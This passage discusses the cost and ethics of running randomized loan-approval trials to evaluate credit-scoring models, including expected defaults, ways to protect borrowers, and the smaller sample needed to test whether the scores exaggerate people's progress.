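About 2,100 of the 7,400 borrowers would default. If each loan were for $1,000, and the lender earned $100 on a repaid loan and lost $600 on a default, the trial would cost it about $740,000. This helps explain why such data are rare. Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of randomly approved loans, which they describe as a unique feature of their data. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data from a German lender that had granted some loans without scoring the applicants. Those customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as the customers the lender had accepted in the normal way.

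A default can also damage the borrower's credit record for years. The lender could make the loans small, explain the trial to everyone who takes part and keep defaults off their credit files. It could also forgive the debts of people who default. But if borrowers know this in advance, they have less reason to repay, and the trial no longer measures how they would normally behave. Limiting the trial to people just below the cut-off would reduce the number of defaults, but the result would apply only to people like them.

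Withholding advice from half the applicants is easier to defend when the lender doesn't normally give any. Both groups must still get whatever reasons the law requires, so the trial can only measure the effect of the extra advice. To find out what behavior the model encourages, the lender could give a third group the actual rule, as the researchers in Kenya did, and let people choose how to respond. The trial wouldn't show what happens once thousands of people have followed the advice and the lender has retrained its model.

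A lender that can't justify 7,400 loans can still test whether its scores exaggerate people's progress. It would need to distinguish a real gain of 3 points from the predicted 12. By the same formula, detecting that 9-point difference takes about 415 loans per group, and about 240 people would default instead of 2,100.
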